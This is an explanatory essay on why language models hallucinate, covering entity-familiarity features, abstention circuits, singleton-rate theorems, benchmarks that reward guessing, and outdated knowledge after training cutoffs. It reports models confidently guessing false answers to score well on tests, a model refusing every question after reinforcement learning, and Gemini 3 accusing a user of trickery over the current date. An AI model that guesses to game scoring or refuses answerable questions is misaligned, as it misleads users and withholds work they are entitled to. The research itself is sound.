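A model could avoid such answers if it detected that a name was unfamiliar and declined to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found signals of unfamiliarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

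One feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four types.

| Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown (a made-up player) |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state and observed the output. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question in a test set about unknown entities, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent a baseball career and a birth date for Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to answer questions about, but on average this direction reduced refusals only slightly. The additions were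 large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

In the same experiments, adding the unknown-entity direction made later attention heads attend less to the name, including the heads that normally fetch facts about it. This would interfere with the last step of recall in Geva's account. The features were found in a model that had only been pretrained, but they also changed refusals in the chat version. Chat training may therefore have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining instead of creating a new signal.

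### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They chose an unfamiliar name and had the model continue the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It produced "Pickleball", a reasonable guess as text prediction, since the next word is very likely to be a sport. Some errors about rare facts follow from the statistics of training alone. When the researchers asked the model the same question as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

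The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and weakens or switches off the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

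This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the model doesn't have the particular fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The likely sequence is as follows:

1. The name "Andrej Karpathy" activates known-entity features, though more weakly than "Michael Jordan" does.
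2. These features suppress "can't answer", so the model goes on to answer.
3. The model has no reliable memory of a paper by Karpathy, but it does associate him with deep learning.
4. A famous deep learning paper therefore becomes a likely answer.

The researchers tested part of this by strongly suppressing the known-entity features, which made the model decline to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be strong.

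### When the push to decline comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used 1,000 questions from each of three test sets, some answerable and some not. One set asks about things nobody knows, such as future events, and the other two supply a text that may not contain the answer. The researchers measured which way a model leaned before it wrote anything:

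Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts a refusal)

They listed 17 tokens that start refusals, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. A positive Δ therefore predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually higher for answerable questions (mean AUROC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

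Because every layer adds to the hidden state, the researchers could split Δ into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. To find the components that mattered, they gave each one an adjustable gate that scaled its output between zero and full strength. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components whose gates did not follow this push made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier than those that promoted declining. Even when a model correctly declined, the running total of these contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers.

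Nguyen and colleagues then boosted the components that favour declining to answer. A boost of up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold boost did not eliminate the unwarranted answers. By contrast, boosting the components that favour answering very strongly brought unwarranted refusals close to zero. The researchers conclude that the models have a signal that a question is unanswerable, but that it acts late and is often too weak to overcome a tendency to answer.

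Removing the answering components mostly made models answer more often, although it was expected to make them decline more often. Of all cases, 31.7% switched from declining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The removal also made Δ much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. So these components seem to help distinguish the two kinds of question, as well as pushing the model towards an answer.

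Summing the contributions also discarded useful information. A small classifier given the separate contributions chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. But the standard for a correct choice is crude. In one case, the model was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures were "not returned to parliament". Asked whose key figures did return, it replied that Labour's did not. The study counts this as a failure to decline, but a reader might well consider it a useful correction.

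These experiments support the view that a model can answer even when its hidden states carry a signal that it should decline. They fit less well with the idea that declining is the default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features seem to be on from the start, while in these ten models a tendency to answer builds up first. Both findings could be right, since the models were trained differently and an unsolved research question is a different problem from an unfamiliar name.

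### Wrong answers from facts the model has

A model can also recognise the names in a question and have the relevant facts stored, yet still answer wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because he is so closely associated with "special relativity".

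The researchers switched off web search and asked separately about the two facts needed to answer each question. The last column gives the share of wrong answers for which the model got both facts right.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong answers | Both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 36% |
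| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 45% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may overstate its ability. A model could also get one of the separate facts right by luck. Still, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain all these errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no mistakes and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the two scientists, but often failed to use the right fact when it was only in their weights.

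Hu and colleagues explain this as a contest between the association that the question calls for and a more common one that acts as a shortcut. In their model, roughly,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (frequency of shortcut association / frequency of correct association) × (confidence of shortcut / confidence of correct path)

where the frequencies are those in the training text. If the shortcut is common enough, it wins even though the question rules it out. But the derivation assumes that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two associations, and that is a large part of what needs explaining. The simplest version of the theory, that models just pick the more famous scientist, turned out to be wrong. All eight set-ups made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The researchers suspect more specific links, for example between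 a scientist and an award, but they could not inspect the models' internals or training data to check.

The model correctly treats both scientists as familiar. These errors occur later, when it uses what it has stored, so a better detector of unfamiliar names would not prevent them.

### Familiarity and truth

The known-entity features respond to names, and a name by itself is neither true nor false. In "Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*" and "Darwin wrote *A Room of One's Own*", the hidden state at "Darwin" is the same because later tokens cannot affect it, so any familiarity signal there is also the same. If the model distinguishes the true sentence from the false one, it must do so at a later token. Familiarity still helps predict errors, because a model tends to have more facts about names that appeared often in its training data.

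*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that a model can register a name as familiar and still describe the person inaccurately. The study asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, to describe famous, obscure and made-up athletes in one sentence. Before the model wrote a word, its internal activity separated famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly at every size. Yet the four models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient standard raised these scores to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals, although a third of the answers were about made-up athletes.

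It was much harder to tell from the models' internal activity which answers about famous athletes were right, and the results varied by model. Ferrando and colleagues also had to look beyond their familiarity features to predict mistakes. In a small Gemma chat model, they found that a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain things separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

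## Why training leaves models guessing about rare facts

A model cannot recall a fact that its training text never contained, but it often guesses instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

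The paper argues that pretraining makes such guesses more likely and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward them. The argument about pretraining extends an earlier theorem by two of the same researchers, which relates a model's errors to the number of facts that appear only once in its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic facts are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also assume conditions more favorable than real ones: every fact in the training data is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world never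 changes, and the model writes without a prompt.

Suppose ten training documents each give someone's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different private person's. An estimate of the chance that an eleventh document from the same source gives a birthday missing from the first ten is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, here 3/10. This method goes back to Alan Turing. It works because if we remove one of the ten at random, the remaining nine lack its birthday only if it was about a private person, which has a 3/10 chance.

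The argument then goes as follows:

1. About 30% of new text from this source states birthdays that the training data lacks.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, so about 30% of what it writes will be birthdays it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones.
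4. Nearly all of that 30% will therefore be false.

A model that only repeated its training documents would make no mistakes, but it would model the source poorly because it would give no probability to the new statements that make up 30% of real text.

For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

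where n is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible for lunches, since there are vastly more false stories about lunch than true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes this version of the bound almost useless for them.

If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Authors, libraries and publishers mention books and articles repeatedly, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent references, although models are notorious for doing so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. The invented Karpathy paper suggests another cause, since the model gave it a famous title associated with his field.

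Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), tested the prediction in controlled simulations and found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its errors, which is consistent with a trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

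### Generating and classifying

The 2025 paper generalises the theorem by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and recognising it. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training source contains only valid ones. It then sets a classification test. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which the source produces them, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

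err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that the model produces an error when it writes |
| err_iiv | The share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | The number of valid texts divided by the number of errors |
| δ | Miscalibration: for the texts that the model scores above 1/\|E\|, the gap between their total probability in the model and in the source |

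The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is to score an error above the threshold. The model then generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice the 1/(2|E|) probability that it appears in the test. The second is to score a valid text below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the low-scoring texts the same total probability as they have in the source. Each valid text among them can have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the total must go to errors.

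A model that must name a birthday for someone who never appears in its training data might give each date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This is right for the errors but wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 0.997. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

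Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing. Suppose the text answers questions about obscure dates correctly 20% of the time and with "I don't know" the other 80%. A model that reproduces these proportions still names a date 20% of the time, and that date is nearly always wrong.

For many questions of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a sharper version of the 2023 result, which also covers prompts and abstention:

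err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. If N is a billion and the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, the second and third terms are about 0.005 each, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8%. The bound could not be much higher, because a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate.

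The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it, and the theorem predicts errors on the missing ones. The model may have memorised every birthday that appears once. Training text mentions the capitals of countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors on them.

### Ways out of the bound

The bound applies to calibrated models, and pretraining tends to produce those. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts it scores above the threshold, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should correct the imbalance. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

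A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program that has a calculator and a table of questions with their answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of text because people write "I don't know" far less often. Its δ is therefore large, and an error rate of zero is consistent with the bound. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline questions about unfamiliar names, which partly avoids hallucination in the same way.

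Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that in the 2023 framework, giving up calibration is not enough on its own to prevent errors. A model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones, and once it does, more data alone does not remove the errors. This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it holds only for arbitrary facts. A model that has learned to add, for example, can produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data.

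Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. If every book in a library credited *The Origin of Species* to Wallace, a model trained on those books would "hallucinate" by naming Darwin. The theorems are about how far a model strays from its source, which coincides with falsehood only under the assumption that the source is accurate. Real training text contains mistakes, and a model may reproduce them in addition to making the errors that the theorems predict.

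Rare facts don't explain every error. Besides their questions about scientists, Hu and colleagues asked 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Answering that one requires only knowing what a car wash is for. DeepSeek got 36.4% of the 500 wrong, and Gemini got 3.6% wrong.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues claimed that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. They argued from computability theory that every model gets some questions wrong even though the answers are computable. The same is true of every computer program. Their definition of hallucination also includes any departure from the correct answer, even "I don't know", so their argument does not rule out a model that makes no false statements.

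Results on learning formal languages are more mixed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner that sees only valid strings and gets no feedback on its errors can eventually produce only new, valid strings, even if it cannot identify the language. Such a learner has no outside check of the kind Shanahan asks for. Kalavasis and colleagues then found that, for broad classes of languages, a learner that avoids invalid strings must also leave out some valid ones. Similarly, a model that declines questions will miss some it could have answered correctly.

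### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train the guessing away after pretraining, and to some extent they do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the 2025 paper published in *Nature*, focuses more on why the problem persists. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

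They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, minus 1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many false answers. With a prompt stating that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the models should always guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to declining to answer rather than to having less knowledge.

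Guessing raises scores on the usual tests, but it would be hard to measure from outside the companies how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing those scores. Pretraining alone produces a tendency to answer, and a developer might fail to remove it for other reasons, such as users' dislike of refusals.

### Stating the price of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

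p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3

At 70% confidence the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model does better to abstain and score 0. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The two options are equal at 75%. At a target of 0.9 the penalty rises to 9, and at a target of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

The *Nature* paper tried this with four leading models from 2025. It also added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with the safeguard.

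| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they looked at the penalised score. Penalising errors without telling the models would also have favoured the safeguard, but stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in an exam and abstain when mistakes have serious consequences. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always abstained.

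Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target. A model that does well on a test that states one may still have to estimate how much a mistake would matter, which is a different skill.

### Telling models to abstain, and training them to

Smaller open models seem to respond mainly to the wording of the instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 1,000 factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and ran the key comparisons on half of them. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained 91% of the time. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, raising the target also made the models abstain slightly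 less often, when it should have made them abstain more.

To test whether this was because the models lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them a candidate answer, supplied the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even then, they hardly applied the rule. Their responsiveness to the target was 0.037, on a scale where ignoring it scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1. A rise in abstention under a stated penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model is using its probability of being right to decide whether to answer.

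No developer had trained these models for the task, so the result does not refute the proposal to change the tests. Training with a penalty helps in some cases. In 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning that penalised wrong answers, which makes abstaining the better choice when an answer is likely to be wrong. According to Moon, their models that were each trained for one penalty did well when that penalty was high, beating a cut-off applied by outside software, but a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Moon also cites work from 2026 in which similar reinforcement learning led a model to abstain on every question.

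Moon had similar trouble training OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to decide when to answer and when to abstain. After training on examples at two targets, the model did not follow other targets consistently, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line. Training at four targets made it answer less as the target rose, but its decisions still did not match the rule in its training examples closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance. A fixed degree of caution seems easier to train than caution that adjusts to the stakes.

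### How much models guess

Models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on a factual test called AA-Omniscience with what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

The rate is 100% for a model that never declines to answer and 0% for one that declines every question it would otherwise get wrong. The formula gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini on the SimpleQA figures above.

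The hallucination rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets 6 of the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and gets 9 of the other 60 wrong has a rate of only 15%, even though it gives more false answers. The rate also excludes lucky guesses, because they count as correct.

Questions about things that do not exist avoid both problems, since every substantive answer is wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and told them they could reply "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, and was 2.5% for the full-size GPT-5. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in its family, so a model does not need to store a great many facts to identify questions it cannot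 answer.

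## Out-of-date answers and the training cutoff

A model can also give a stale answer, one that was true when people wrote its training text but is false now. This can happen even if the answer appeared in that text thousands of times. If someone asks in December 2026 who the UK prime minister is, a model trained on text up to 2025, with no search, will almost certainly answer "Keir Starmer". That was right until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took office (Xinhua, *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister*, 2026). The model's weights stopped changing before then, so it gives the same answer it would have given in 2025.

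New models have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the model was released on 1 September 2026, but its training data ends in June. Burnham had been prime minister for six weeks by the release date, but the latest relevant news the training data could contain is Starmer's announcement on 22 June that he would step down once Labour had chosen a successor.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

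The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes for the end of the training data. A model's knowledge of a particular subject may be much older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how predictable each version was to a model, using

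perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every token 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

Models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched the Wikipedia of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But RedPajama, whose training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were older versions. Most came from general web crawls, because a crawl made in 2023 also picks up old copies of pages, some dating back to 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed many, including a pair that differed only in spacing. Removing duplicates can also make a model more dated. The Pile's creators had deliberately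 included the 2020 Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on a deduplicated Pile matched an earlier date.

The gap persists in somewhat newer models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on Llama 3.1 8B and got May 2019, more than four years before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. They also used a grammar test to find the first year for which a model is more likely to continue a phrase like "In 2022 there" with "is" or "will" than with "was". For the same model, this gave 2022, only a year or two before the cutoff.

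Training data probably covers the last months before a cutoff thinly because people keep writing about events for years. If events get 100 web pages each in their first month and 10 in each later month, an event from two years before the cutoff will have 330 pages in the training data, and one from the final month will have only 100. Web crawls will also have copied the older pages more times.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) looks for models' training cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the dates at which their scores drop.

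| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gives | Scores dropped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Models are evidently poor sources on their own cutoffs. The early drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash might reflect sparse data, but the model declined to answer 99% of the later questions, so its developers may have trained it to be cautious. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two drops correspond to two stages of training. However, at least eleven models from nine companies had their first drop on one of two dates a week apart in February 2023. A common cause, such as a change in the questions or in web data that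 all the companies use, seems more likely than nine companies having matching training schedules.

Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the published date.

### Why stale answers are hard to spot

When DeepSeek-V3 was asked repeatedly for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a different date each time, which showed that it was guessing. A model that learned that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister will keep giving his name, even after he has left office. The name is familiar and the model correctly recalls what it learned, so neither low confidence nor a missing memory shows that the answer is out of date.

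In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which facts had changed between a model's training cutoff and April 2026. They tested six open models with up to 9 billion weights, using dated records of who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies. Measures of confidence and consistency had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54, about as good as guessing. Methods that read hidden states for signs of truth or uncertainty did little better, at 0.53 to 0.56, but a probe trained specifically to recognise changed facts reached 0.80 to 0.93. Another probe distinguished names that had once been correct from names that appeared nowhere in the records, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, so outdated and invented answers differ inside the model.

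The first probe's success is puzzling, because nothing in a model can register an event that happened after its training. Perhaps the probe detects that a fact is likely to change. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses only the history of the post:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−changes per year × years since the cutoff)

Britain changed prime minister five times in the ten years to June 2026, or 0.5 times a year. For a model with that cutoff, the formula gives a 22% chance that its answer is out of date six months later and a 63% chance after two years. For posts that had changed hands before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71, higher than any confidence measure, while the probe had 0.91. The probe must therefore pick up more than how often a post changes hands.

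Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on what each model has learned. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, which could account for some of the difference.

A model trained in 2025 might have a truth signal that marks "Keir Starmer is the prime minister" as true. If the signal still did so after someone else became prime minister, it would be following the training text rather than the world, as in the example of the library that credits Wallace with Darwin's book.

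### How often models give the old answer

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind showed that language models get worse at predicting text the further it is past their training period, and that making the models larger does not solve this. In 2023, Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that tested models' answers directly. Models without search did badly on the questions about facts that change quickly.

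Later tests showed that a model that gives an outdated answer has often learned the current one too. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports that on evolveQA, a test built from dated reports by cloud companies and the World Health Organization, models often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when answering freely. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office holder in four open models that had only been pretrained. Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one in 4% to 10%. Starting the question with "As of" and a date brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Copying a single hidden state from the dated question into the undated one also changed the answer in 72% to 85% of them.

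Much newer models do the same thing, sometimes far more often. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change and counted a model as having learned of it if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models met that standard. But when the question asked only which province an old address was in, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52% and Grok 4.7 in 41%. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised six of the models to 100%.

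Some models seem to give the old province because the question contains an old address. When the question used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

### Models that do not know the date

A language model has no clock, so unless its input contains the date, it has to infer the date from its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked small OLMo 2 models for the current year in ten ways. After pretraining, the answers varied widely, but after instruction tuning they were always 2023, the most common year in the tuning data.

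Many chat systems therefore insert the date into the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, a system prompt stating a different year changed the year the models gave in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tenses matched the new year in only 1.7%. Phan and Nguyen found that even with today's date in the system prompt, ten of twelve models answering without step-by-step reasoning gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. The date worked better in the question itself. When the question gave the date with "as of" and reasoning was switched on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

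Changing the date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six open models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 typically turned 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because most of these shifts cancelled out.

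Some models reject the correct date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up current information. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a user who asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, which treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025.

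A model without search has little evidence for judging claims about recent events, so the replies are more reasonable than they look. If a model's training data ends in 2024, a true report that Andy Burnham is prime minister and a hoax that Boris Johnson has returned to office would both contradict that data. Accepting every such claim would make the model easy to fool, but it has to accept some of them to learn the news from users.

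### Updating a model without retrieval

A date in the prompt can bring out a newer fact only if the weights contain it. A model whose training ended before Burnham took office won't name him as prime minister whatever date it is given, though the date might make it warn that its answer could be old. Developers can also put important news in the system prompt. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Anthropic reportedly did this for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff, whose system prompt stated that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025. This works for a few major news items, and search can supply other recent facts.

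Developers can also use dates in training. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes how Dhingra and colleagues pretrained models in 2022 on text labelled with its date, so the models could link facts to times. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on data chosen to align their answers with a particular year. Both methods help a model choose between an old fact and a new one, but the new fact must still be in its training data.

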